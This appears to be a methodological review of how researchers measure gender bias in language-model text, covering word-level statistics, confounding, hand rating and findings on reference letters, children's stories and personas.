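The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of words tested. With 2,000 words, each would need a z-score beyond about 4.2 instead of 1.96. "Driven", at 2.99, would fail, reasonably, because about six of 2,000 unbiased words would score that far from zero by chance. The correction is strict enough to discard some real differences. Gentler methods limit the expected share of false positives in the list, rather than the chance of having any. Testing a lexicon that the researcher wrote beforehand avoids most of the problem, because it involves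 only a few tests.

Researchers can also require a word to pass a significance test in more than one model or dataset. Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, asked four models for feedback on 600 school essays, changing only the description of the student (for example, female or male). They kept words with a z-score beyond 1.96 and at least 30 occurrences, then focused on those that were significant for more than one model. If errors in different models are independent, only about 2.5 of 2,000 unbiased words would pass in the same direction for two given models. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026), which doesn't study gender, uses a similar check. It calculates z-scores separately on two benchmarks and ranks each word by the lower score, so a word must be distinctive on both to rank high.

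Individual words often do not replicate well, which is a good reason not to base an argument on one adjective. In the study by Tan and colleagues, half the essays were about community service and half about a landform on Mars. The top words for students' gender and ethnicity overlapped by only 24–38% between the two topics, compared with 63–72% for descriptions of achievement, learning needs and motivation. Many of the unmatched words were near-synonyms, so the themes were more stable than the word lists.

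### Words that cluster within texts

A text that uses a word once is likely to use it again, so the word counts overstate the number of independent observations. The standard error formula treats every word as a separate random draw, which makes the confidence interval too narrow.

The name "Matilda" is an extreme example. Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues (2016), in *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora*, counted it in 409 works of fiction from the British National Corpus. Male authors used it 408 times (56.7 per million words) and female authors 169 times (20.2 per million). The ratio is 2.8, with a confidence interval of about 2.3 to 3.4 by the standard formula, and a chi-squared test gives a p-value below 0.0001. But all 408 uses by men are in one book, and the 169 by women are in four. Three tests that compare texts instead of words give p-values of 0.19, 0.44 and 0.78,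 so there is no good evidence that male authors favour the name.

If a model gives nearly the same answer every time, 30 outputs from one prompt may contain little more information than one. Suppose each text in the "driven" example appeared twice. The copies would add no evidence, and the odds ratio would still be 3.11, but the interval would shrink to 1.8–5.3 and z would rise from 2.99 to 4.23, just enough to pass the strict threshold for 2,000 words. Low temperatures and prompts that allow little variation make such repetition more likely.

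The remedy is to treat the text as the unit. Lijffijt and colleagues recommend any of three methods:

- A t-test compares the word's average rate per text in the two groups, taking into account how much the rate varies between texts.
- A rank-sum test puts all the texts in order of their rates and checks whether one group tends to rank higher.
- A bootstrap test repeatedly draws texts at random from the collection, with replacement, and recalculates the difference each time.

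Mildenberger proposes shuffling the labels instead. In a study of gender, the researcher would reassign "man" and "woman" to whole texts at random, recalculate the ratio and repeat this many times. If the real ratio is more extreme than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. The method assumes that the two groups' texts are of comparable length and type. Mildenberger also tried the standard word-by-word test on Irish parliamentary debates, comparing 1991–2000 with 2001–2010. About 40% of the 193,170 different words differed significantly between the two periods at the 5% level. Some of these differences must reflect real change in the language, but debates on different subjects would produce many such differences even if the language stayed the same.

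A quick safeguard is to count the texts that contain the word, so that ten uses in one letter count once. Su and colleagues appear to have done this for their stories about urban places. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) measured the share of podcast episodes containing "delve", a word that ChatGPT overused. When they removed the channels that used the word most, its rise after ChatGPT's release was nearly unchanged. Researchers can run the same check on generated text. If an adjective is no longer associated with men or women after they remove the two or three letters that use it most, it should not be on the list.

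Koplenig (2019) argues in *A non-parametric significance test to compare corpora* that classical tests are inappropriate for collections of text in general, because nobody drew the texts at random. This objection is weaker for language models, whose outputs are random draws for a given prompt, but it still applies to the prompts, which the researcher chose. Huang's 360 teacher evaluations, for example, came from only 12 prompts. Redrawing the evaluations within each prompt would show how much the result might change if Huang ran the same prompts again. To learn whether the result would hold for other teachers and subjects, a researcher would need many more prompts and would have to redraw the prompts themselves.

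### Different topics and jobs

An odds ratio can be large and precise but have little to do with gender if the texts about men and the texts about women cover different subjects. Suppose a model uses "caring" for 5% of its adjectives about nurses and 1% of its adjectives about engineers, whatever the person's gender. If 80% of the women in the texts are nurses and 80% of the men are engineers, "caring" makes up 4.2% of the adjectives for women and 1.8% of those for men. The odds ratio is 0.42, a clear female lean, even though it is exactly 1 within each occupation. More text would only narrow the interval around 0.42.

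Matched prompts prevent this by giving both genders the same jobs. When the groups already differ, researchers can calculate a ratio within each job and then combine the ratios, or they can choose comparable texts from the start. Nakandala and colleagues chose comparable channels in their study of Twitch. Male streamers were more popular on average, and busy chats have shorter and more emotional messages, so a plain comparison would have mixed up the effects of gender and popularity. To avoid this, they matched 200 female streamers with 200 male streamers whose channels had similar numbers of messages. In the more popular half, words about the streamer's body and looks were typical of women's channels, and gaming terms were typical of men's. In the less popular half, the objectifying words did not stand out, and women's channels had more greetings, such as "hello" and "bye".

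Monroe and colleagues likewise compared senators' speeches only within a single topic. When they studied gender, they also compared only Democratic women and men, because Democrats had more female senators and talked more about women's issues. The clearest difference among these senators was whether they called the adult in an abortion a "woman" or a "mother". Yakura and colleagues matched texts even more closely to identify words that ChatGPT uses more than people do. They compared texts by humans with versions that GPT models had edited, so the subject was the same on both sides.

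Differences between jobs are a nuisance to be removed only when the prompt states the job. If the model chooses the job, making the woman a nurse is part of how it treats gender, and a comparison within jobs leaves that out. Researchers can report both the overall odds ratio, which includes the model's choice of job, and the ratio within jobs, which shows how its wording differs for the same job.

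### What a name carries besides gender

Names can confound a comparison just as jobs can, because a model may respond to the ethnicity, class or age that a name suggests.

Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Having Beer after Prayer?*, measured how much ethnicity alone can change the adjectives models use. They asked models in Arabic for stories about a named character, using 340 Arab and 232 Western names for men and 537 Arab and 424 Western names for women. They then calculated an odds ratio for each adjective, where a ratio above 1 means the adjective is more likely in stories about characters with Western names. They picked out the adjectives that fit known stereotypes from those with the 50 highest and 50 lowest ratios.

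Every model used "poor" more often in stories about Arab men than in stories about Western men, and words for poverty and tradition were also more common in stories about Arab women. Words for likeable and high-status people were more common in stories about Western characters of both genders. Many of the stories about Arab characters began with the character being born into a poor and modest family. Picking stereotyped words from the extremes of a sorted list runs into the problems of rare words and multiple tests, but chance is unlikely to explain the result for "poor" because it recurred across models.

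Some of the associations also depended on gender. "Wealthy" leaned towards Western names among men, but words for wealth were not frequent in stories about women with Western names. Words for dominance leaned towards Arab names only among men, while words for benevolence, such as "generous", leaned towards Arab names among women. A comparison of men with women could therefore give different results for Arab and Western names. If a study used mostly Arab names for men and mostly Western names for women, "poor" could appear to lean male because of the names' ethnicity.

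Changing two traits at once causes the same difficulty even without names. The worked example in *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models* compares recommendations for Asian women with those for White men. "Rice" has a log-odds ratio of 3.77, or an odds ratio of about 43. This comparison can't separate the effect of gender from that of ethnicity, though ethnicity is probably the cause here. A researcher could separate them by comparing Asian women with Asian men, and White women with White men.

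Stating the gender instead of using a name avoids the problem but makes the prompt less realistic. Tan and colleagues tried both kinds of prompt and found that names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily affected the feedback less, and less consistently, than explicit descriptions of the student. A study based on names therefore needs more text to detect a difference, and researchers must balance the names for ethnicity, class and age before they can attribute that difference to gender.

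## What does reading by hand add to the counts?

An odds ratio compares only how often a word occurs, even with balanced names and plenty of text. Someone has to read the texts to find out what the word means in its sentence and whether readers would notice the difference.

### What counting misses

A count does not show whom an adjective describes. Wan and colleagues print a letter that Alpaca generated for the actor Christoph Walters. It mentions his work with "battered women". If the software tags "battered" as an adjective, the word counts toward the men's total, although it describes the women he helped.

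Negation can reverse a word's meaning. *A Close Reading Approach to Gender Narrative Biases in AI-Generated Stories* (Raffini, Macori and colleagues, 2025) quotes a ChatGPT story in which a man frees a woman and she tells him, "You didn't save me. You only broke the cage." A program that counts rescue words would find "save" here. Muthukumarana and colleagues' bedtime-story study left out a word if the grammar or a nearby cue such as "not" showed that it was negated. Under this rule, "not kind" counts toward neither kindness nor unkindness.

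Irony is harder for software to detect. If a story calls a man "our fearless hero" while he hides in a cupboard, the software still counts "fearless" as praise. This probably matters more for fiction than for reference letters.

Word counts can combine different senses of the same word. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* gives "lead" as an example of an agentic word and reports that it occurred 63 times in arguments aimed at men and 47 times in those aimed at women. But in one of the arguments aimed at men, which says a carbon tax "could lead to job losses", the word is part of a phrase meaning "cause" and is unrelated to leadership.

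Other words differ by definition, such as "actress" and "actor", which name the same job. Both are among the most distinctive nouns, probably because nearly a fifth of the biographies that Wan and colleagues' letters were based on were of actors (567 of 3,014 for each gender). Tagging errors can also hide a word's meaning. The "multi" on ChatGPT's list of female adjectives probably comes from "multi-talented" or "multifaceted", so it may be part of a compliment.

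A trait can also appear without any of its usual words. One of the ChatGPT letters describes a man as "unafraid to speak his mind and challenge the status quo". This description is plainly agentic, but it matches none of the ten entries in Wan and colleagues' agentic lexicon.

Wan and Chang (2024), in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, tested how well word lists recognise agentic and communal language. They had ChatGPT rewrite sentences from biographies in an agentic and a communal version, and people checked the labels. Matching words against the lists correctly labelled only 46.65% of 373 test sentences. But this equals the share of communal sentences in the test (174 of 373), and the method's other scores also fit a program that labelled every sentence communal. The lists may therefore have found almost nothing to match, in which case the test is little evidence of how accurate a match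 is when there is one.

A classifier that Wan and Chang trained on similar sentences scored 91.69%. The classifier from the earlier reference-letter study had scored about 90% on its own test data but scored only 66.49% here. A trained model's results, like those from word lists, still need to be checked by hand, preferably on the same kind of text that the study analyses.

### Wan and colleagues' lists, word by word

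Wan and colleagues' top-ten lists for ChatGPT show how much depends on context. They say the models tend to use stereotypical words, and give "respectful" for men and "warm" for women as examples. Here are all twenty adjectives, sorted by their most likely meaning in a reference letter:

| Likely meaning | Distinctive of men | Distinctive of women |
|---|---|---|
| Warm, considerate or modest | respectful, humble, generous, kind | warm |
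| Emotional | none | emotional |
| Admired or appealing | charming, reputable, authentic | stunning, amazing, indelible |
| Unclear without the sentence | broad, past, proud | unnoticed, weekly, multi, environmental, contemporary |

None of the men's adjectives is clearly agentic, and four of the ten are communal in the ordinary sense. Only one of them, "kind", appears in any of the study's nine lexicons, which class it as feminine and communal. The women's list has "warm" and "emotional", but half of its words reveal little or nothing about character.

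Some of the odd entries probably come from stock phrases. In a reference letter, "unnoticed" most likely comes from "has not gone unnoticed", which is a compliment, although the word alone looks like an insult. "Proud" may describe the letter's author, as in "I am proud to recommend him". "Weekly" could come from a magazine title or a weekly show, since many of the biographies were of performers. "Emotional" and "stunning" could describe a woman's performances rather than the woman herself.

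The nouns are mixed too. Men's include "expert", "flair" and "integrity", and women's include "beauty" and "delight". But women's also include "trailblazer", "icon" and "force", the last of which is in the study's agentic lexicon. A sample letter for an actress calls her "a true force to be reckoned with".

These lists therefore give little support to the idea that ChatGPT calls men agentic and women communal. It would be just as hasty to conclude that ChatGPT praises men for their kindness, because the published table gives neither counts nor odds ratios, and some of the words may have appeared only a few times. Wan and colleagues' better evidence that ChatGPT describes men as more agentic comes from whole lexicons and from classifying sentences.

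To make the lists easier to interpret, Wan and colleagues picked out the words that could fit one of their nine lexicons and ran the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) on them. The test uses embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts are close together. It measures whether the women's words are closer than the men's to a set of female names, or to words about family. A positive score means that the words fit the stereotype, and ChatGPT's adjectives scored 0.49 for names and 0.54 for family.

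Dropping "weekly" before such a test is sensible, but the selection weakens the result. If the researchers had applied their printed lexicons strictly, "kind" would have been the only male adjective left, so they must either have chosen more loosely or tested a single word. They also chose the words after seeing which were distinctive of each gender, so their expectations may have influenced the choice. And because embeddings reflect how people use words in general, a positive score means that the selected words have stereotypical associations elsewhere, but it doesn't show what they meant in the letters.

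Reading the sentences would answer that more directly. For the 50 most skewed events in their Wikipedia study, Sun and Peng read each sentence in which the software had detected one of the events and discarded the false detections. Wan and colleagues also print excerpts from matched letters, such as "great to work with" for a woman and "a standout in the industry" for a man. They selected these by hand to illustrate the bias, so the excerpts cannot show how common it is.

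### How to run a check

Researchers can avoid that problem by drawing texts at random, either from the full set or in a fixed number from each model or topic so that none is missing. If the prompts come in matched pairs, raters can compare the two texts side by side, which is easier than scoring each text on its own.

Raters should not know which text is about the woman. Researchers can replace names, pronouns and words such as "actress" with neutral ones, and put the two texts in random order. In *Analysing Differences*, the researchers neutralised gender words by hand to test a language model they used as a judge. Such words had appeared in 98% of the arguments for women and 73% of those for men. The pattern of scores across 19 categories hardly changed, with correlations of about 0.99 between the results before and after neutralising.

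The order of the two texts mattered more. When the researchers swapped them, the judge's scores were consistent in only 75% of cases for messages and 81% for arguments, so the researchers averaged the scores from both orders. Neutral wording also cannot always hide the intended audience. One argument for lowering the voting age, aimed at women, mentions reproductive rights, and most raters would guess the audience from that.

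A written guide tells raters what to look for. Wan and Chang's guide defined agentic language as achievement-oriented and communal language as social or service-oriented, gave an example of each, and allowed "neutral" as an answer. *Towards Fair Rankings* (2025), a study of gender bias in documents, gave crowd workers instructions and examples and discarded the answers of anyone who scored below 80% on the test questions.

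Several people then rate each text independently, and researchers take the majority answer or the median score. Researchers also need to know how much more the raters agreed than they would have by chance. If two people each labeled 90% of letters "neutral" and 10% "biased" at random, without reading them, they would still agree on about 82%.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

**α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ**

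- Dₒ is the observed disagreement between raters.
- Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the same ratings were distributed among the texts by chance.

If the observed disagreement is 0.2 and the disagreement expected by chance is 0.8, alpha is 0.75. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The ordinal version, for ranked scales, treats a disagreement between −2 and +2 as worse than one between +1 and +2. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommended relying on ratings with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.80.

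Many studies instead use Fleiss' kappa, which makes a similar correction for unordered categories. *Towards Fair Rankings* reports a kappa of about 0.58 for whether a document leaned male, female or neutral. Wan and Chang report 0.90, but they first removed ambiguous sentences and counted ChatGPT's target label for each sentence as a third rating, so their higher figure doesn't show that people find agentic language easier to recognise than bias.

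High agreement among raters also doesn't show that they agree with a measure. *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (Kumar, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) used embeddings to score how stereotyped a story was. Three raters compared 100 pairs of stories, and in each pair only one story's prompt specified a personality. The raters' kappa was 0.66 in English and 0.69 in Hindi, and most of them chose the personality story as more stereotyped in 66% of the English pairs and 72% of the Hindi pairs.

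Kumar and colleagues take this as support for their score. It supports their finding that personality prompts can increase stereotyping, but to validate the score they would have to show that it matches the raters' choice in each pair of stories.

The value of reading by hand also depends on what the raters are asked. In *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, the researchers reviewed 1,200 stories by hand and rated how coherent they were and how well they followed the prompt. The ratings averaged 5 out of 5 on both measures, but they provide no evidence about gender.

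### Do readers notice what the counts find?

Muthukumarana and colleagues had three raters read 50 matched pairs of bedtime stories, each with one story for a daughter and one for a son. For each pair, the raters judged which story had more agency, communion, ability, career emphasis and family emphasis, on a scale from −2 (much more in story A) to +2 (much more in story B). Their instructions were to consider the characters' actions and the whole plot rather than individual words, and to note evidence for their scores where possible.

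The raters agreed fairly well, with alphas of 0.76 to 0.80 for every scale except career, which had an alpha of 0.85 but from only 13 pairs. The researchers then used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the median ratings with the differences in word counts. The correlation is 1 if the two measures put the pairs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Scale | Listed words in a 150-word story | Correlation with ratings |
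|---|---|---|
| Communion | about 7 | 0.67 |
| Agency | about 5 | 0.25 |
| Family | fewer than 1 | 0.12 |
| Ability | about 3 | 0.04 |

Only the correlation for communion was clearly above zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.47 to 0.81. The researchers could not test the career lexicon because it has just eight words and had only two matches in all 100 stories.

Noise explains part of the weakness. A family lexicon that finds less than one word per story cannot rank stories reliably, even if it works well over thousands of them. Noise is a poorer explanation for agency, because the stories contain nearly as many agentic words as communal ones. A more likely reason is that stories often name kindness outright but show agency through events. For example, a girl who slips out at night to relight the lighthouse shows initiative even if the story never calls her "bold".

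With only 50 pairs, the true correlation for agency could still be moderate. The balance of agency against communion had a higher correlation than agency alone, at 0.49, though communion may account for much of that. The three raters were also a narrow group, all aged 18 to 25 with engineering backgrounds and Sinhala as their first language, though they were fluent in English. The protocol doesn't mention hiding the child's gender from them, so expectations about gender may have influenced some scores.

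The researchers also had a language model, which they call GPT Astra-6, score the same pairs using the same criteria. Its scores agreed poorly with the median human scores. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was between 0.18 and 0.36 on the four scales.

Model judges have done better on other tasks. In *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025), a study of stories about social relationships, two models matched the majority view of four human raters on 69% to 86% of labels. They did best at judging which character had higher status and worst at identifying the main character. In *Analysing Differences*, people, like the model judge, significantly more often chose the messages and arguments for women as warmer or more emotional and those for men as more direct or practical.

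That last result sets a standard that is easier to meet than the bedtime-story test, because it concerns the average over many pairs. A judge that is often wrong about single pairs can still get the average direction right if its errors are unrelated to gender. Researchers can therefore use a noisier judge to find the overall direction of a model's bias than to identify individual biased texts.

The bedtime-story counts show that the models' vocabulary changed with the child's gender. The ratings support using communal words as a rough measure of warmth, but they give much less support for using agentic words to measure how much initiative the characters show. Muthukumarana and colleagues therefore describe their main results as differences in language use, not in what the characters do or what opportunities they have.

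Other studies that rely on counts alone need the same caution, particularly studies of fiction. Counts may work better for reference letters, which often state traits directly ("a natural leader"), but researchers would need to check this separately. Rating 50 pairs by hand takes little work compared with generating thousands of texts, so researchers have little reason to skip it.

### Reading for plot

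Raters using a scale can judge only the qualities it covers. In close reading, a method from literary studies, researchers examine a few texts in detail without deciding beforehand exactly what to look for. Raffini and colleagues used it on 15 stories of about 500 words, five each from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The prompt specified a main character, a villain, a helper, a "desired character" and a dispatcher (who sends the hero on the quest), but did not mention gender. For each story, the researchers recorded the characters' gender, descriptions and actions on a form, then analysed the plot.

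Eleven of the 15 main characters were women, including all ten from Gemini and Claude. All 15 villains were men. The heroines climbed ridges, escaped threats and confronted their enemies, so they would probably score high on a count of agentic verbs.

The plots were more traditional. In one Gemini story, the heroine flees the villain and the man she desires saves her. In another, a mysterious messenger steps in during the final confrontation, and in a third, an aspiring artist finds her courage through a successful male artist. In Claude's stories, a man usually stepped in to protect the heroine when the conflict became physical. A list of adjectives would not show this, because it depends on who does what to whom and when.

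The result for villains is strong despite the small sample. If each villain were equally likely to be a man or a woman, all 15 would be men only about once in 33,000 tries. The claims about rescues rest on only a few, fairly similar stories from each model. Gemini's heroine was always called Elara, and all of Claude's plots resembled crime fiction. The prompt may also have influenced the results, since the roles come from Vladimir Propp's analysis of folktales, in which the hero is typically a man and the person he seeks is a princess. Raffini and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and the possible influence of the roles.

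A reader who expects a stereotype may find one in almost any plot. In one Gemini story, a female ship captain tries to save a man, reversing the usual rescue, but she fails and everyone dies. Raffini and colleagues interpret this as suggesting that the bias is impossible to overturn. They also count stories in which a man saves a woman as biased, and they describe the resilient heroine as a stereotype because she appears so often. Each interpretation is defensible, but together they leave few plots that could count against the conclusion that the stories are biased. The paper reports no measure of agreement between readers and does not mention hiding the characters' genders from them.

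Close reading is better at suggesting what to measure than at measuring it. For example, several raters could answer the question "Whose action ends the final conflict?" for hundreds of stories, with letters in place of the characters' names and neutral pronouns. If the raters agree, researchers can restore the genders and calculate an odds ratio for rescuing, as they would for an adjective.

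## Which adjectives and traits do models tie to each gender?

Models tend to use more communal words for women and more agentic words for men, though most of the gaps are small. More of the studies find the communal difference than the agentic one.

### Reference letters

Wan and colleagues studied two sets of letters. ChatGPT wrote the smaller set, 120 letters, from bare descriptions. The larger set was based on gender-swapped biographies, with 6,028 letters from ChatGPT and 4,228 from Alpaca.

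They calculated odds ratios for nine lexicons in the smaller set:

| Lexicon | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Masculine | 1.25 |
| Agentic | 1.18 |
| Ability | 1.08 |
| Leadership | 1.07 |
| Standout | 1.06 |
| Professional | 1.00 |
| Communal | 0.91 |
| Feminine | 0.85 |
| Personal | 0.84 |

Every ratio except the one for professional words leans in the stereotypical direction, but only modestly. If agentic words made up 5% of the words in letters for women, a ratio of 1.18 would put them at about 5.8% in letters for men. The published table has no counts or confidence intervals. For 1.18 to be statistically significant, agentic words would have to occur about 280 times for each gender, or nearly five times per letter. The masculine ratio of 1.25 adds little independent support because the masculine and agentic lexicons overlap heavily.

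The larger set provides stronger evidence. Wan and colleagues used software to classify each sentence by whether it was agentic, positive or formal. They then calculated the share of each kind of sentence in every letter and compared the averages for men and women with t-tests. A t-value is the difference between two averages divided by its standard error, and here a positive value means a higher share in letters for men:

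| Kind of sentence | ChatGPT, t | Alpaca, t |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 10.47 | 8.42 |
| Positive | 5.93 | 1.47 |
| Formal | 1.48 | 3.04 |

Wan and colleagues describe all six differences as significant, but they used a 10% threshold. ChatGPT's result for formality and Alpaca's for positivity both have p-values of 0.07, so neither is significant at the usual 5% threshold.

The clearest gender difference for both models is in agency. However, t-values grow with the number of letters, and with about 3,000 letters per gender, a t-value of 10.47 corresponds to a gap of only 0.27 standard deviations. If the shares roughly follow a bell curve, a random letter for a man would be more agentic than one for a woman about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The true gap could be somewhat larger because the classifier makes mistakes, which would shrink the measured gap if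 they are random.

### Other texts about women and men

In the 360 teacher evaluations that Huang generated with GPT-4, words about approachability and support were associated more with women. "Supportive" is among the ten most distinctive adjectives for women in engineering and economics, as is "inclusive" in engineering and psychology. Neither word is on any of the men's lists. Words about how entertaining the teacher was were associated more with men, while praise for excellence was balanced between men and women.

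The men's top ten adjectives had an average odds ratio between 1.6 and 2.0, depending on the subject. These ratios look larger than the ones for letters, but they come from the extremes of sorted lists based on 30 evaluations per gender. Huang also grouped the words into themes after seeing which gender they leaned towards. The result for support words is plausible, but this study alone does not establish it.

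Soundararajan and Delany (2024), in *Investigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models Through Text Generation*, supplied the adjectives themselves. They took 299 adjectives that people see as masculine or feminine, such as "assertive", and had four models use each one in a sentence about a man and a sentence about a woman. This gave them 598 sentences per model. They then looked at the other gendered adjectives that each model had added on its own. For each kind of adjective, the odds ratio compares how many sentences about men and about women contained an added one:

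| Model | Added masculine adjectives | Added feminine adjectives |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.37 | 1.04 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 1.03 | 0.98 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

A model that followed the stereotype would have an odds ratio above 1 for masculine adjectives and below 1 for feminine ones. Only ChatGPT 4 meets both conditions, and only barely. ChatGPT 3.5 added masculine adjectives more often to sentences about women, and the smaller Llama 2 model added feminine adjectives slightly more often to sentences about men.

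Soundararajan and Delany conclude that all four models are biased, partly because of a separate test in which they trained a classifier on the sentences. The odds ratios do little to support this. With 299 sentences about each gender, none of the eight ratios is significant at the 5% level, which would require a value above about 1.38 or below about 0.73. When a model used an adjective more for one gender, the lexicons assigned it to that gender only about half the time, roughly what chance would produce.

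Llama 2 13B departed from its instructions by replacing some adjectives when describing men. When the prompt asked for a sentence about a "pretty" man, it wrote about a "handsome man". It also replaced "fragile" with "delicate" and "sweet" with "kind". These are single examples, but they suggest a preference that the odds ratios would miss, because the ratios treat all feminine adjectives alike.

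Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Large Language Models across Multiple Languages*, also used a fixed list of words, but had GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 pick the ten that best described a person, given the person's name, age, gender and occupation. They used 1,200 prompts in each of six languages (English, French, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese and Korean). Their score divides the rate for women by the rate for men, so a score above 1 means the word leans female, unlike in the usual odds ratio.

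Communal words leaned female for all three models, though only slightly in Japanese for ChatGPT and GPT-4. Words for personal qualities leaned male in every language. Words for standout performance mostly leaned male too, but only slightly in Spanish for GPT-3, French for ChatGPT and Japanese for GPT-4. The paper presents these scores only in charts of whole categories, so their sizes are hard to compare with those in other studies.

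Ding and colleagues also had the models write two-line dialogues and sorted them by topic. In GPT-4's dialogues, the topic often depended more on the combination of speakers than on the gender of either one. In English, careers were the topic of 42% of the dialogues between two women and 56% of those between two men, but of at most 10% of those between a woman and a man. Appearance came up mostly between women, and was the topic of 40–52% of the dialogues between two women in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, but at most 8% in English, French and Spanish.

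*Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) analyzed 2,700 open-ended descriptions of imaginary people written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." specified a man, woman or nonbinary person from one of five ethnic groups. To find the words that distinguished each group, the researchers used the z-score and informative prior from Monroe and colleagues' work on political speeches.

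Most of the distinctive words for men and women describe looks. The men's list includes "beard", "jawline", "broad", "muscular" and "tall", and the women's includes "delicate", "petite", "beautiful", "grace" and "curves". The men's words mostly describe build and grooming, while several of the women's are judgements of attractiveness. The focus on looks may come partly from the request for a self-description. The distinctive words for nonbinary people are mostly about gender itself, such as "identity", "norms" and "expectations", much as in Ostrow and Lopez's stories.

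The words for women also depended heavily on ethnicity. "Petite" and "delicate" distinguished Asian women, "strength" and "resilience" Black women, and "vibrant" and "curvaceous" Latina women. The general list for women mixes these portrayals and includes "latina" and "hijab", so it may not describe any one group well.

### Stories for daughters and sons

All of these texts describe the woman or man in the prompt. A model can also write for a woman or a man, as when a parent asks for a bedtime story for a daughter. Comparing stories written for girls and boys shows what the model offers each, which may not match how it describes them.

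Muthukumarana and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on this kind of text. Each of their requests gave the narrator's role (such as father, aunt or teacher), the child's gender and the country the family came from. They used 12 roles and 35 countries, and asked each of 16 models for five stories per combination. They dropped 4,327 of the 67,200 planned stories because the model had refused or the output was empty, too short or otherwise unusable, which left 62,873 for the analysis.

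The researchers counted agentic and communal words with published dictionaries, and words for narrower traits with other lists. They then fitted a Poisson regression, a standard method for counts, to compare stories for sons and daughters that share the same language model, narrator and country. If stories set in one country contain unusually many communal words, for example, this affects both sides of the comparison equally. The regression also adjusts for the stories' length and combines the comparisons into one ratio.

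| Kind of word | Frequency in stories for sons, compared with daughters |
|---|---|
| Assertiveness | +18.9% |
| Ability | +13.0% |
| Agentic | +8.5% |
| Morality | +1.7% |
| Family | −3.7% |
| Communal | −6.7% |
| Sociability | −14.4% |

These are frequency ratios, but odds ratios would be nearly the same for words this rare. The 95% confidence intervals are narrow, at 7.8% to 9.3% for the agentic increase and 6.1% to 7.3% for the communal decrease. The researchers also shuffled the "daughter" and "son" labels among comparable stories 2,000 times, and every difference in the table remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Career words were more than twice as frequent for sons, but they appeared only 320 times in total, about once in every 200 stories.

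The overall figures don't show the large differences between models. GPT-4.1 used agentic words about equally often for both genders but about 6% fewer communal words for sons. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, used 10% more agentic words for sons and about the same number of communal ones. The two models would have similar scores on a measure of the balance between agentic and communal words, although GPT-4.1 mainly varied its communal words and Gemma its agentic ones.

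Muthukumarana and colleagues also calculated such a score. Across all the stories, the ratio of agentic to communal words was 16% higher for sons. The ratio was higher for sons in all 15 models that had enough usable stories for a separate estimate, and the difference was significant in all but Mistral 7B, where it was about 2.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the newest models in the study, had the largest difference, at about 49%.

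The choice of model affected the use of agentic words much more than the child's gender did. In stories for daughters, Gemma 3 12B used 46 agentic words per 1,000 tokens and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B used 17.

With the models pooled, stories for sons had more agentic and fewer communal words than stories for daughters, for every narrator and every country. The agentic gap was 0.4% for families from the Philippines and 16% for families from Iran. A male narrator did not significantly change the agentic or communal gap, but he did widen the gap in sociability words, which were 18% less frequent for sons with a male narrator and 11% less frequent with a female one.

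It is less clear how the child's gender influences the wording. One likely explanation is the main character's gender. If models write about girls for daughters and boys for sons, some of the difference could come from how they describe female and male characters. The study counted words across whole stories, so its data cannot confirm or rule this out.

The researchers also examined the internal activity of one small model, Llama 3.2 3B. They could read the child's gender from it with more than 99% accuracy, which is unsurprising because the prompt stated the gender. They then replaced part of that activity with activity from a prompt for the other gender. This did not reliably change the rates of agentic and communal words more than random replacements of the same size did. The gender information might affect the story through other parts of the network, or the experiment may have been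 too small to detect the effect.

Other studies of children's stories also vary the child's culture and the language. Muthukumarana and colleagues write that *Biased Tales* (Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) found gender differences in the main characters' attributes and in other story elements. According to *BIASEDTALES-ML*, its multilingual successor, the original study also found that stories about non-Western children emphasised traditional themes more often than modern ones. *BIASEDTALES-ML* generated stories for every combination of its conditions in eight languages, so the effect of the language can be separated from that of the child's culture. The content of the stories varied across both languages and social conditions, so a gap measured in English may differ in size elsewhere.

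### Writing as a woman or a man

A prompt can also tell the model to write as a woman or a man. Kumar and colleagues did this with prompts that described, for example, a female teacher in India writing a lesson plan. They used 50 occupations and gave most personas a personality, such as a very agreeable or very manipulative one. Six models produced 23,400 paragraphs in English and Hindi.

The researchers measured stereotyping with embeddings instead of word counts. They calculated how much closer each sentence was to a collection of male-stereotyped sentences than to a collection of female-stereotyped ones, and gave each paragraph the score of its most extreme sentence. Compared with leaving a persona's gender unstated, specifying it shifted the score toward that gender's stereotypes, and the shift was larger for male personas.

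Several personality traits had a larger effect than gender. Machiavellian and psychopathic personalities shifted the score in the male direction, as did agreeableness, honesty and humility, and conscientiousness, by similar amounts. Openness and emotionality shifted it in the female direction. Agreeableness and honesty are among the most prosocial traits tested, so their male shift conflicts with Kumar and colleagues' statement elsewhere in the paper that prosocial traits tend to reduce the male lean.

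The result for agreeableness is odd, because an agreeable persona should have moved the score towards the female-stereotyped sentences, which used words such as "empathetic" and "cooperative". The score may therefore also measure something else, such as how businesslike a sentence is. The study is better evidence that a persona's personality can change the wording than that models attach particular traits to men or women.

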